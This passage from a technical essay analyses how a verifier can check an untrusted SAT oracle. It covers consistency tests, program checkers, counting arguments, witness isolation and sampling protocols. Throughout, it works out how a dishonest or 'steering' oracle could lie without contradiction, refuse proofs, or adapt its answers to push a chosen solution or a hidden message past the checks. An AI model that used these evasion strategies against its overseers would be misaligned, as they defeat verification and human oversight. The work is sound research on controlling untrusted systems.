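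Robustness is hard to combine with a canonical solution. Suppose a search goes through N candidates in order and takes the first one that most of its k reviewers accept. Changing about k/2 of the kN judgements, a fraction of about 1/(2N), can reverse the verdict on one candidate and may change the result. The tolerance ε must be smaller than this fraction, so the verifier would need more than 4N checks. Verification therefore saves effort only if each candidate has many more than four reviewers.

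Even a verifier too weak to carry out the computation must also have a description of it. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to perform, and they have not yet tested their protocols in experiments.

### An oracle that refuses to prove anything

No proof system can force the oracle to take part. The oracle can block the canonical solution by failing a single proof, which leaves the verifier with no output.

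The oracle gains less by refusing here than under random constraints, where a refusal may lead the verifier to draw new ones. Here, a second attempt at the same question leads to the same canonical solution, so the oracle benefits only if the operator changes the question or stops asking for proofs. For example, if the operator reshuffles the variables after every failure, the canonical solution changes each time, and the oracle can keep refusing until one suits it. The operator may be tempted to reshuffle because an honest oracle that cannot count solutions fails in the same way, and the verifier cannot tell the two apart.

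## Can comparing answers expose a false no?

When an oracle cannot or does not prove its "no" answers, the verifier can still compare its answers with one another. A formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable with x1 = 0 or with x1 = 1, so some combinations of answers cannot all be true. Comparison exposes faulty programs and dishonest oracles whose answers conflict, but not an oracle that answers as if w* were the only solution, because those answers are always consistent. To catch that oracle, the verifier needs something else to compare the answers with, such as a known solution, a known share of yes answers or a second oracle.

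### The three-formula test

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, add a consistency test to the prefix-query algorithm. They apply it to a program B that may answer satisfiability questions incorrectly.

1. Ask B whether the formula is satisfiable. If B answers no, stop and report no.
2. Put 0 and then 1 in place of the next variable, and ask B about both of the resulting formulas, the two halves.
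3. If B answers yes to at least one half, go on with that half. If it answers no to both, stop and report three formulas, namely the one that got a yes and its two halves.
4. Once every variable has a value, check the finished string. If it fails, report the last formula, because B answered yes about a formula that is plainly false.

When step 3 reports three formulas, B must be wrong about at least one of them, but the test doesn't show which. If B answers yes about the three-variable formula and no about both the formulas with x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, the mistake could be the yes or either no. The search as a whole never gives a false yes, because it reports success only when it has a satisfying assignment.

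### Making a faulty program reveal its errors

The test finds a contradiction only if the verifier starts from a formula that leads to one. Gutfreund and colleagues showed how to find such formulas by querying B about its own errors.

We can ask whether there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which the search above finds no solution. This question is in NP because the witness is x with one of its solutions, and a checker can run the search on x to see that it fails. We don't ask whether B is wrong about any formula of length n, because the error could be a false yes. Confirming a false yes means showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, which may have no short witness. Since the question about x is in NP, it translates into an ordinary formula, Φ, and the next step is to run the search on Φ itself.

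Suppose the search does fail on some satisfiable formula of length n, so that Φ is satisfiable. There are three possible outcomes:

- The search on Φ runs into a contradiction and reports three formulas (or one, if the final check fails).
- B answers no about Φ, which is a false no.
- The search finds a solution of Φ. This solution contains a satisfiable formula x on which the search fails, so running the search on x produces either a contradiction or a false no about x.

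Each outcome yields at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them.

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT fails like this at infinitely many lengths. Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that no deterministic polynomial-time program can be right with probability at least 5/6 on every distribution of formulas that an efficient sampler can generate. The fraction is 5/6 because the sampler has to output formulas of one length at a time, and two runs of the procedure can produce up to six candidates of the same length. The program is wrong on at least one of them, so a random choice among the six finds an error with probability at least 1/6.

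For randomised programs the figure is 97/100, assuming NP ≠ RP. RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes. In both versions, the sampler is tailored to the program it tests.

Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, noticed that the same argument raises the guaranteed error rate for randomised programs from 3% to almost 1/6 if the sampler may output formulas of varying length. One formula in three gets a wrong answer, but a randomised program may give that wrong answer only slightly more than half the time, so the guaranteed rate is about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

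Vereshchagin then doubled the rate to almost 1/3. His sampler runs the program many times on each of the three formulas. If the program gives each answer to some formula more than a third of the time, it is wrong about that formula at least about a third of the time, whichever answer is correct, so the sampler outputs that formula. Otherwise, the sampler chooses among the three with probabilities that guarantee an error rate of about 1/3, whichever formula the program gets wrong. This result left open whether the rate can reach 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

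None of this necessarily gives the verifier evidence it can use. If B answers no about Φ, the verifier can't tell whether that answer is false or B makes no such errors at that length. A dishonest program could therefore hide its false answers by answering no again. Gutfreund and colleagues raised the problem of building a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a formula on which the program fails and a solution that proves the failure. Vereshchagin reports a later result of this kind, which assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. For any such algorithm that searches for satisfying assignments, a sampler can then produce formulas with known solutions on which the algorithm finds no solution at least two thirds of the time.

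### Lies that leave no contradiction

A steering oracle leads the search to a particular solution rather than to none. Suppose it steers the search to 101 in the three-variable formula, whose solutions are 010, 011, 101 and 111. At every step, the verifier asks about both halves of the remaining assignments.

| Formula that got a yes | Answer about the 0 half | Answer about the 1 half |
|---|---|---|
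| the whole formula | no (false) | yes |
| solutions beginning with 1 | yes | no (false) |
| solutions beginning with 10 | no (true) | yes |

Asking about both halves makes the oracle give two false answers instead of one. But every formula that gets a yes has one half that also gets a yes, so the three-formula test never finds an inconsistency.

If the oracle is a fixed program, its answers to other queries can still expose an error. A program that wrongly answers no to the formula with x1 = 0 during the search will give the same answer when someone asks about that formula separately. The search then fails on a satisfiable formula, and the method of Gutfreund and colleagues applies, provided that the verifier has the program's code and the program is efficient. Both conditions matter because Φ has to describe B's whole computation. An oracle that tries every assignment of a 300-variable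 formula takes about 2^300 steps, so nobody could write down Φ for it. Gutfreund and colleagues mention that Atserias later removed the need to see the code, but his method still requires the program to be small.

An oracle that remembers earlier questions is harder to catch than any fixed program. It can steer a search by answering no for the half with x1 = 0, then answer yes when the same formula arrives as a new problem, so the verifier has no fixed list of wrong answers to find. *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (Mahmoody and Xiao, 2009) stresses that a cheating prover can adapt its answers to the verifier's coin tosses, while a static oracle can't, because its answer to every possible question is settled in advance. Christiano's fresh instances come closer to a static oracle, since each receives only one question.

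### Repeated, disguised and planted questions

Repeating a question exposes random errors. It also exposes separate instances that do not share a target, if two of them give different answers. Instances that all compute w* by the same rule will always agree.

The verifier can disguise a repeated question by renaming the variables, or by exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 for some of them. Suppose the instances follow jsteinhardt's rule from the earlier discussion and aim for the first solution that contains the pair 11. In the original formula this is 011, so they answer yes when asked whether a solution begins with 0. Now the verifier replaces x2 with its opposite, which gives

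(x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3).

The solutions become 000, 001, 101 and 111. Only 111 contains 11, so the instances answer no to the same question about x1, and the contradiction exposes them.

This works only if the instances apply their rule to the disguised strings. To get a message to people, an oracle must instead steer the string they will read after the verifier undoes the disguise. If it knows the original formula, it can look for a renaming that turns the original into the disguised one. That is a search problem in NP, so an oracle strong enough to steer can probably solve it.

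A different kind of test uses planted solutions. The verifier picks a random string, writes random clauses that the string satisfies, and asks whether the resulting formula is satisfiable. The answer is yes by construction, so a no is false. An oracle that wrongly answers no to 1% of such formulas has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 tests. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, provide harder planted questions. The verifier applies the function to a random input and asks for an input that gives the same output. But this mainly tests ability, and a steering oracle is already highly capable.

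A coordinated oracle passes by telling the truth about the planted formulas and lying only about the real one. If the oracle couldn't tell them apart, the verifier could hide each real question among 99 planted ones, and an oracle that lied about one question at random would lie about the real one only 1% of the time. But it is hard to make the formulas look alike. Clauses that describe a working computer program don't resemble random clauses, and the verifier would already have to know a solution to the real formula to plant one in it.

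### Comparing several oracles

Comparing answers reveals much more when the verifier has two oracles and can assume that at least one is honest. Suppose they disagree about whether the three-variable formula has a solution beginning with 0. The verifier runs a prefix search with the oracle that answered yes. If the search finds a solution, the other oracle's no was false. If it fails, the oracle that answered yes is not honest, so the other one must be, and its no was true.

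The verifier can settle every disagreement this way, and when the oracles agree, the honest one guarantees that the answer is correct. Two oracles are therefore enough to guarantee that the verifier finds the alphabetically first solution. With 300 variables, resolving a disagreement at every step would take fewer than 45,000 extra questions. The honest oracle can refute every false no with a solution, so it never has to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

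*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) studies this task for much harder problems and calls a procedure that performs it a selector. It proves that selectors exist for the hardest problems in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP. Without an honest rival for comparison, a single oracle for those problems cannot be checked unless EXP^NP equals NEXP, which has not been ruled out.

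Comparing oracles to expose a false no assumes that at least one of them is honest. Fischer, who proposed such a comparison, conceded that this assumption fails if all the oracles adopt the same deceptive strategy.

### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan studied what a verifier can do with one program and no honest rival. They wanted to check a program's answer to a particular question without trusting the program or proving that its code is correct. Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, define a checker as an efficient randomised algorithm that may question the program and satisfies two conditions for every instance x:

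1. If the program is right about all instances, the checker gives the correct answer for x with high probability.
2. Whatever the program does, the checker gives either the correct answer for x or "don't know" with high probability.

A checker for SAT would stop a fixed program's false "no" answers from changing which solution the search returns. The verifier would run the checker on each prefix query and stop at any "don't know", so the search would return either the alphabetically first solution or nothing. Unlike the method of Gutfreund and colleagues, a checker doesn't need the program's code or any limit on its running time.

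Nobody had found a checker for SAT by 2013, when Holenstein and Künzler called the existence of one a long-standing open question. Mahmoody and Xiao wrote that there was no widely held belief either way. A problem has a checker exactly when both its yes and its no answers have interactive proofs in which the prover only answers further questions about the same problem. These proofs need to withstand only static liars. SAT's yes answers have such proofs. The difficulty is again with the no answers, because the sum-check protocol for them needs a prover that can count solutions.

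*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* notes that research on interactive proofs produced checkers for the hardest problems solvable with a counting oracle, as well as for the hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP (exponential time). A verifier is therefore better able to check an oracle that counts the solutions beginning with 0 than one that reports only whether any exist.

Mahmoody and Xiao found that progress on some other famous questions would also show that SAT has a checker. One question concerns the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium always exists, so a program that answers that there is none must be wrong, and the verifier can check any equilibrium it receives. If one could solve SAT by asking for equilibria, SAT would have a checker too. SAT would also have one if someone proved,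 by the usual method of reduction, that one-way functions exist if NP-complete problems are hard. Mahmoody and Xiao took this as a sign that such results will be difficult to prove.

Holenstein and Künzler credit Rubinfeld with the result that a problem has a checker if it is both downward self-reducible and *random self-reducible*. A problem is random self-reducible if one can turn any question into a few random questions and compute its answer from theirs. Each random question, seen alone, must reveal nothing about the original except its length.

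Polynomials have this property. To learn the value of a degree-d polynomial at a point, the verifier draws a random line through the point and asks for the values at d + 1 other points on it. The polynomial has only one variable along the line, so these values determine it along the whole line, including at the original point. SAT has the first property but isn't known to have the second.

### Counting the yes answers

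In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow worked out what would follow if SAT were random-self-reducible. Their argument uses a check that catches false noes without requiring proof of any no. The verifier draws many random questions from a source where it knows what share have yes as the correct answer, and it requires a certificate, such as a satisfying assignment, for every yes. The oracle can then understate the number of yes answers but not overstate it.

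Suppose the correct answer is yes for half the questions from the source, and the verifier draws 10,000. The number of questions whose correct answer is yes will be between 4,850 and 5,150 more than 99% of the time. If the verifier requires at least 4,850 certificates, an oracle that gives more than 300 false no answers will almost certainly fail. With a million questions, the margin is about 1,500 either way, so the share of questions that can get a false no without detection drops from 3% to 0.3%.

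Feigenbaum and Fortnow combine this count with a random self-reduction to test a no answer about a formula x. Suppose the reduction turns x into ten random questions. The verifier runs the reduction 9,000 times with fresh randomness and sends all 90,000 questions at once.

To make the verifier accept a false no about x, the oracle has to lie at least once in each of the 9,000 repetitions (ignoring the tiny chance that the reduction itself errs), so at least one of the ten positions must contain 900 or more lies. The verifier rejects if any position falls 600 or more short of its expected number of yes answers. The 900 lies can therefore pass only if that position contained at least 300 more satisfiable questions than expected, which has a chance of at most e^(−20), or about one in 500 million.

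*On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) uses the same count to protect a single question. The verifier hides the real question at a random position among k random ones. The count limits the oracle to roughly √k false answers, so if the real question looks like the others, its answer is unlikely to be false. With the 10,000 questions above, the chance of a false answer to the real question would be about 3%.

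Both uses need the correct share of yes answers. The verifier usually can't compute it, and the oracle could give a false value, so Feigenbaum and Fortnow give the verifier the right numbers for each input length as trusted advice. Mahmoody and Xiao show that, with such advice, every problem in NP has a tester that detects programs that are wrong on a noticeable fraction of random questions.

An oracle can steer the search without being wrong that often. It can answer all the random questions correctly and give a false no on only one prefix of the real formula. A shortfall of one in 10,000 is far too small to notice.

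The same weakness appears when the verifier counts solutions instead of questions. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) describe a protocol by Akavia and colleagues for problems where the verifier knows the number of solutions, |W|. A random hash leaves about s solutions, the prover lists them, and the verifier takes the first in alphabetical order. The prover can change the verifier's choice by leaving out the first solution, and the list will still have a plausible length.

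Akavia and colleagues respond by repeating the procedure with t different hashes and using the result of one repetition chosen at random. Suppose s is 100 and t is 100 million. The complete lists should contain about 10 billion entries in total, with a typical deviation of at most 100,000. To change the result with probability 1%, the prover must leave something out of a million lists, which lowers the total by at least a million entries, enough for the verifier to notice. This prevents steering, up to a small error, but the verifier needs a reliable figure for |W| and has to read billions of entries.

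### Why the questions are hard to disguise

Tests that hide a real question among others would work far better if the verifier could make any formula look like a random one. This is probably impossible for SAT, at least when the verifier fixes all its questions in advance. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem had a random self-reduction of that kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

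This follows from the counting check. If SAT had a random self-reduction, the 90,000 questions and their certificates would form an interactive proof that x is unsatisfiable, using a single exchange of messages and some fixed advice. Unsatisfiability can't have such a proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, for much the same reason that a few rounds are probably not enough to force a canonical solution.

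The theorem requires the distribution of each question to be exactly the same for all formulas of a given length. Bogdanov and Trevisan note in their survey that it doesn't apply if the distribution depends on the formula even to an exponentially small degree. Their 2005 theorem removes this requirement. It covers any method that fixes its questions before seeing any answers and solves every instance of an NP-complete problem using an oracle that is right about nearly all random instances of some NP problem. If such a method existed, the hierarchy would again collapse to the third level. So if a SAT oracle is wrong about a small fraction of random formulas, a verifier probably can't correct its errors by asking it other questions fixed in advance.

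Neither theorem covers a verifier that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Holenstein and Künzler still listed that case as open in 2013. In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues show that such adaptive questions can achieve more than questions fixed in advance. Their example is a set that contains every n-bit string from some unknown threshold onwards. To test whether a string belongs to the set, the verifier can find the threshold by binary search, using questions that don't depend on the string. Under a plausible assumption, NP contains sets that allow a disguise with adaptive questions but not with questions fixed in advance.

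But the definition guarantees that the questions hide the original instance only when the answers are correct. After a false answer, a later question may reveal something about that instance, so an oracle could lie early to learn what the verifier is really asking.

A question is also easier to disguise when each oracle sees only part of the conversation. Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe a result by Beaver and Feigenbaum that for any yes/no question of n bits, a verifier can use n + 1 separate oracles so that each learns only the question's length. The verifier uses the random line described above and sends one point to each oracle. With a single oracle that sees every message, hiding an NP-complete problem this well would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The separate oracles have to evaluate a polynomial that extends the original problem, which may be much harder than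 deciding satisfiability. They must also answer correctly, because the scheme doesn't check their replies.

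## How well random constraints can single out one solution

An oracle can answer as if w* were the only solution without contradicting itself, but it cannot make w* satisfy parity checks that the verifier drew at random. So far, this protection has depended on the verifier knowing roughly how large W is. Without that estimate, the verifier has to guess how many checks to add and can lose this protection.

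### Guessing the number of checks

Suppose solutions have n bits and the verifier knows nothing about |W|. It can draw k at random from 0 to n, add k parity checks and find a candidate with prefix queries. It then asks the oracle whether any other solution passes the checks. If the answer is no, the verifier keeps the candidate. Otherwise it starts again with a new k and new checks.

With an honest oracle, a run succeeds if exactly one solution passes. Let N be the number that pass and λ = |W|/2^k its average. The quantity N − N(N − 1) is 1 when N = 1 and never positive otherwise, so its average is a lower bound on the chance that N = 1. Any two solutions both pass with probability 2^(−2k), which makes the average of N(N − 1) at most λ². Therefore

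Pr[exactly one solution passes] ≥ λ − λ².

Ben Daniel uses this bound in *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation*. If k is log2|W| rounded up, plus one, then λ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and the chance of singling out one solution is at least 3/16. The verifier draws that k with probability 1/(n + 1). Counting every k for which λ is at most 1 raises the guaranteed success rate to about 2/(3(n + 1)) if solutions are rare among n-bit strings. The success rate with an honest oracle is thus of order 1/n.

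A steering oracle reports w* as the only survivor whenever w* passes, and otherwise says that nothing passes. Since w* passes k checks with probability 2^(−k), its success rate is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 2^(−n))/(n + 1) = (2 − 2^(−n))/(n + 1),

or just under 2/(n + 1). This holds for every target because a coin toss decides whether each check requires an even or an odd number of 1s. If all checks required an even number, the string of all 0s would always pass.

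With 300 variables, the steering oracle succeeds in 0.66% of runs, and an honest oracle is guaranteed to succeed in at least 0.22%. The exact figures for the three-variable formula with solutions 010, 011, 101 and 111 are below.

| Number of checks | Exactly one solution passes | 111 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Average | 25% | 47% |

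Drawing k from some other distribution doesn't help. If a method draws its checks without reading the formula and succeeds with probability at least p for every W, it must do so when w* is the only solution. So w* passes the checks with probability at least p, whether or not there are other solutions.

The success rate therefore doesn't expose the steering oracle. The oracle returns the same solution every time, and about half its successes come in runs with no checks. These patterns distinguish it from an honest oracle with a large W, which would return varied solutions, mostly when k is near log2|W|. But an honest oracle with a single solution would behave exactly like the steering one, and the verifier cannot determine which case applies. A verifier that keeps drawing until a run succeeds gets w* after about 150 runs on average.

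### What an estimate of |W| changes

Suppose the verifier knows that |W| is 2^60 and always uses 61 checks. An honest oracle then succeeds in at least a quarter of runs, while w* passes with probability 2^(−61). The verifier can also work from an estimate of |W| that may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. It then draws k, the number of checks, from about 20 values, which keeps the honest oracle's success rate near 1% or above and the probability that w* passes below 2^(−50).

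Only a lower bound on |W| protects against steering. Suppose the verifier of a 300-variable formula knows only that |W| is at least 2^40 and draws k from 41 to 301. An honest oracle needs fewer than 1,400 runs on average, so it will almost certainly succeed within 14,000. The chance that w* ever passes in those 14,000 runs is about 1 in 20 billion. An upper bound only speeds up the search. If |W| is known to be at most 2^20, the verifier can draw k from 0 to 21, but the steered rate rises to about 9%.

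The lower bound must come from a trusted source or be something the oracle can prove.

### Proving that a set is large

Goldwasser and Sipser devised a protocol for proving lower bounds on the size of a set. *A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size, and applications* (Haitner, Mahmoody-Ghidary and Xiao, 2009) states it for any set whose members the verifier can recognise. If the set has at least s members, an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 1 − δ. If s is at least 1 + ε times the set's size, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the prover does.

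Suppose the oracle claims that |W| is at least 2^60.

1. The verifier draws 46 parity checks. If the claim is true, at least 2^14 = 16,384 solutions should pass on average.
2. It asks the oracle for 12,288 different solutions that pass.
3. It tests every one against the formula and the checks, and accepts the claim if all of them are valid.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a true claim fails with probability below 0.1%. If |W| were only 2^59, about 8,192 solutions would pass, and the chance of finding at least 12,288 would be below 0.05%.

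The oracle can leave solutions out but cannot invent them, so the protocol catches only overstatements of |W|. A steering oracle benefits from understating |W|, and it can do so by claiming that w* is the only solution and supplying w* as proof that |W| is at least 1. The verifier can't refute this without a second solution, which it doesn't have. The verifier could require proof that |W| is at least 2^40 and stop if the oracle supplies none, but it would then also reject an honest oracle whenever W is smaller than that.

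Proving a lower bound on the number of non-solutions gives a useful upper bound on |W| when solutions make up a noticeable share of all strings. But among 2^300 strings, having one solution or 2^60 solutions leaves almost exactly the same number of non-solutions, and the protocol can't detect so small a difference.

A prover can show an upper bound on a set's size with a protocol that Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, trace to Fortnow. They explain that the verifier needs a uniformly random member of the set, which the prover must not know. Suppose the prover claims that a set has at most 2^20 members, and the verifier secretly holds one of them, x. The verifier sends a random 10-bit hash function and the hash of x, and asks for a list of at most 2,000 members with that hash. If the claim is true, about 1,000 members share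 the hash and the prover can list them all. If the set has 2^40 members, about a billion share it, and the list will almost certainly miss x. This protocol doesn't help the verifier find a solution, because the verifier must already have one to run it.

### Sampling a solution when the size is known

A verifier with a good estimate of |W| can obtain an almost uniformly random solution from a cheating prover in a constant number of rounds, unless it aborts. Haitner and colleagues credit this to earlier work, including the protocol of Akavia and colleagues that picks from lists of surviving solutions. The guarantee Haitner and colleagues state assumes that the estimate has a relative error of at most δ/5. If the prover is honest, the verifier aborts with probability at most δ. With any other prover, either the verifier aborts with probability at least 1 − δ, or its output, conditional on not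 aborting, is within δ of uniform.

"Within δ" means that no group of solutions comes out with probability more than δ above its fair share. With δ = 1%, the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.2%. Then, if the oracle lets the protocol finish more than 1% of the time, a completed run has at most about a 1% chance of producing w*. The verifier can't make δ extremely small, because its work grows with 1/δ.

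The guarantee doesn't restrict the output of an oracle that makes 99% or more of the runs fail. Such an oracle might eventually get w* if the verifier retried after every failure. But an honest oracle fails at most 1% of the time, so it would fail three times in a row with probability at most one in a million. Repeated failures are therefore strong evidence that the oracle is dishonest. They wouldn't be if the verifier guessed k, because most runs would then fail even with an honest oracle.

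In the protocol of Haitner and colleagues, the verifier also supplies a function f that sorts the set into classes, and the protocol returns the sampled solution x with an estimate of the size of its class. The verifier must again stop the prover from understating the size. If the classes divide the n-bit strings into groups of the same unknown size c, there are 2^n/c classes, so a prover that understates c must claim more classes than exist. The Goldwasser–Sipser protocol catches that overstatement. For classes of unequal size, the verifier checks a table of how many members belong to classes of each size.

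This addition requires a much more accurate size. The theorem allows a relative error of at most (δ/(100n))^8, which for 300 variables and δ = 1% is about one part in 10^52. Errors also accumulate when the protocol is repeated with each class size as the input to the next step, so the proof allows only a constant number of such steps.

When solutions are rare, the verifier learns nothing useful about |W| from this method. Although f could sort the 2^n strings into solutions and non-solutions, the method guarantees an estimate only for the size of the class containing a randomly drawn string, and that string is almost certainly a non-solution.

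Holenstein and Künzler studied a case where only the prover knows the distribution from which the verifier is to sample. The verifier outputs a string x and a number p. If the prover is honest, p equals x's probability. A dishonest prover can choose any distribution, but on average (in a sense the theorem makes precise) p is still an upper bound on the probability that the verifier outputs x. They note that simple examples rule out the stronger guarantee that p is always close to the true probability.

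An oracle could therefore make w* certain, but p would then have to be close to 1, so the verifier could tell that the choice wasn't random. A verifier that accepts only tiny values of p would limit the oracle's steering on average. But if W had only one member, an honest oracle could only report p = 1, so the verifier again needs to know that W is large.

All these sampling protocols are approximate. Holenstein and Künzler report that Goldreich and colleagues found a protocol that gives every member of a set exactly the same probability, but its number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. The same work proved that no constant-round protocol can do this.

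### Can reading the formula help?

Random parity checks are chosen without using the formula. A procedure that used the formula to estimate roughly how many solutions it has might add a suitable number of constraints. It could then isolate a solution far more often than once in n attempts. It might also make steering harder, because w* would no longer be subject to the same constraints as if it were the only solution.

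In 2013, Dell, Kabanets, van Melkebeek and Watanabe considered efficient randomised procedures that turn a circuit into another whose solutions are all solutions of the original. They showed that if such a procedure left exactly one solution with probability noticeably above 2/3, NP would be contained in P/poly, meaning that for each input length, some polynomial-size circuit would decide satisfiability for every formula of that length. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. This holds even if the procedure succeeds only on circuits with one or two solutions. They also proved, without any assumption, that for a natural class of procedures that don't read the circuit, the probability of leaving exactly one solution is at most of order 1/n.

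This left a wide gap between 1/n and 2/3 for procedures that do read the circuit. *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (Ben Daniel, September 2026) proved that every positive constant success rate has the same consequence, as does a rate of 10/log2 L, where L is the length of the circuit's description. For a description of a million bits, 10/log2 L is still about one half, so the second result matters only for extremely long inputs.

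Both results hold even if the procedure only has to succeed when W is *affine*, meaning that W is the set of strings that pass some list of parity checks. The proof turns a procedure that isolates solutions with probability ε into one that recognises satisfiable formulas.

1. Take several formulas, each with one solution or none, and assign each a region of the d-bit strings. Combine them into a circuit whose solutions each include a d-bit tag. If the tag lies outside a formula's region, the solution must also contain a solution of that formula.
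2. If every formula is satisfiable, the circuit has one solution for each of the 2^d tags. If formula j alone is unsatisfiable, only the tags in region j remain.
3. Someone who knows the solutions of all the formulas except j can list the circuit's solutions in region j, run the isolation procedure and count how often exactly one of them survives. If formula j is unsatisfiable, these are all the solutions there are, so the count shows a success rate of at least ε.
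4. If all the formulas are satisfiable, the procedure receives the same circuit whichever formula is being tested, so one set of surviving tags has to serve every region. With suitable regions, no set contains exactly one tag from more than a fraction 2/d of them. If ε is greater than 2/d, the count must fall below ε for some formula, which shows that this formula is satisfiable.

An averaging argument then produces a short list of formulas, with their solutions, that can be used to recognise every uniquely satisfiable formula of a given length. This argument resembles the tournament argument about canonical solutions. Valiant and Vazirani's method extends the result to formulas with more than one solution.

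The bound of 2/d comes from a chain of regions, each a random half of the one before. Once a region contains exactly one surviving tag, the next region contains that tag with probability 1/2, the one after with probability 1/4, and so on. On average, fewer than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 of the d regions contain exactly one surviving tag. The steering oracle's rate of 2/(n + 1) came from the same series. The regions must overlap, because if they were separate, a procedure could keep one tag from each and satisfy every test, and the argument could not give a bound below one half.

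The converse is also true, and its proof uses the prefix-query algorithm. If NP is contained in P/poly, a small circuit can find the alphabetically first solution and add constraints that only this solution meets, which isolates it every time. Ben Daniel leaves open the range of isolation probabilities between 1/n, which random checks achieve, and 10/log2 n.

The October follow-up, *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers*, closes most of this gap for procedures that output an explicit list of parity checks, even if they choose the checks based on the circuit. If such a procedure isolates a solution with probability of order n^(−δ) for some fixed δ below 1, then NP is contained in P/poly. When n is one million, n^(−0.99) is only about 15% higher than 1/n. The result also covers procedures that output several lists and keep every solution that passes at least one of them, as long as there aren't too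 many lists. It doesn't cover arbitrary constraints, because the proof relies on the explicit checks to count the solutions that pass.

Success rates still closer to 1/n have weaker consequences. A rate of (log2 n)^A/n for some A > 1 would give circuits of size 2^(O(v^(1/A))) for 3-SAT with v variables. Any rate asymptotically larger than (log2 n)/n would give circuits of size 2^(o(v)), where the exponent grows more slowly than v. A rate of C/n, with C constant, has no known consequence.

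The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis already achieve 2^(o(v)) for 3-SAT, so that conclusion is no longer surprising. The conclusion for rates of (log2 n)^A/n is still surprising because it would contradict a circuit version of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. They also show that the new algorithms are consistent with it.

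### Random weights

Another technique isolates a solution with constant probability whatever the size of W, but it doesn't prevent steering. Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani gave each of the n variables a random weight from 1 to 2n and defined a solution's weight as the total weight of the variables it sets to 1. With probability at least 1/2, exactly one solution has the smallest weight. The verifier finds that weight by asking, for each possible c, whether any solution weighs at most c. For each variable, it then asks whether a solution of the smallest weight exists with that variable set to 0.

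With random weights, an untrusted oracle can always steer the search to a chosen solution w*, because the weights cannot eliminate w* as a parity check can. The oracle answers that no lighter solution exists, then answers every later query as if w* were the only solution. The final string passes verification because it satisfies the formula and has the claimed weight. This does not contradict the limits on isolation, because the smallest weight is not known in advance, and a procedure that had to guess it would usually fail.

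Arvind, Chakraborty and Datta (2026), in *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace*, remove the randomness. Their machine has very little free memory, but it can also use a large memory already full of data, as long as it restores that data at the end. It uses the data as weights to single out one solution. Weights that fail to do this can be compressed, and after enough failures, the compression frees enough memory for a direct search. The machine finds satisfying assignments with two rounds of simultaneous questions to a SAT oracle.

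### Asking all the questions at once

Isolation also lets a verifier send all its questions in one round. In a method by Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby, the verifier draws 4n sets of random checks. For each set and each position i, it asks whether some solution that passes the checks has a 1 in position i. If exactly one solution passes, the answers give each of its bits. A formula with 300 variables takes 360,000 questions, compared with 301 for the prefix-query algorithm.

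*Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting* shows why a verifier that fixes its questions in advance needs on the order of n² of them. The number of solutions, |W|, is again unknown. Suppose a random process puts each n-bit string into W with probability 2^(−K), where K is a hidden random number from 1 to n. A question about a set of far more than 2^K strings almost certainly gets a yes, and one about far fewer almost certainly gets a no. A question fixed in advance is informative for only a few of the n possible values of K, so it provides about 1/n bits of information on average. Finding a solution takes on the order of n bits of information, and so on the order of n² questions. A verifier that can adapt its questions can find K by binary search and then ask only informative ones.

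This also explains why isolation methods that don't read the formula have a success probability of at most order 1/n. A method that isolated a solution with probability p could be used to find a solution with about n/p simultaneous questions, so p can't be much greater than 1/n.

A steering oracle nearly always succeeds against the method of Ben-David and colleagues. If the verifier draws the number of checks uniformly from 0 to n, w* passes at least one of the 1,200 sets with probability 99.97%. The oracle can deny that any solution passes the other sets.

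A single wrong answer from the oracle can spoil the string, so the method tolerates errors in only about 1/n² of all possible questions. *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting* raises this to order 1/n, still with on the order of n² questions, by encoding the solution with an error-correcting code and asking for bits of the codeword instead. Half the bits of each codeword are 1s, so the fraction of correct answers that are yes is zero if no solution passes a set of checks, half if one passes, and clearly more than half if several pass. The verifier can therefore recognise a set that isolates a solution and decode the answers despite a few errors.

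The tolerance of order 1/n for the overall share of wrong answers holds even if an adversary chooses which questions get them. Independent errors are much less harmful. They spread evenly over all the sets of checks, and the code can correct them even when they affect a constant percentage of the answers, however large n is.

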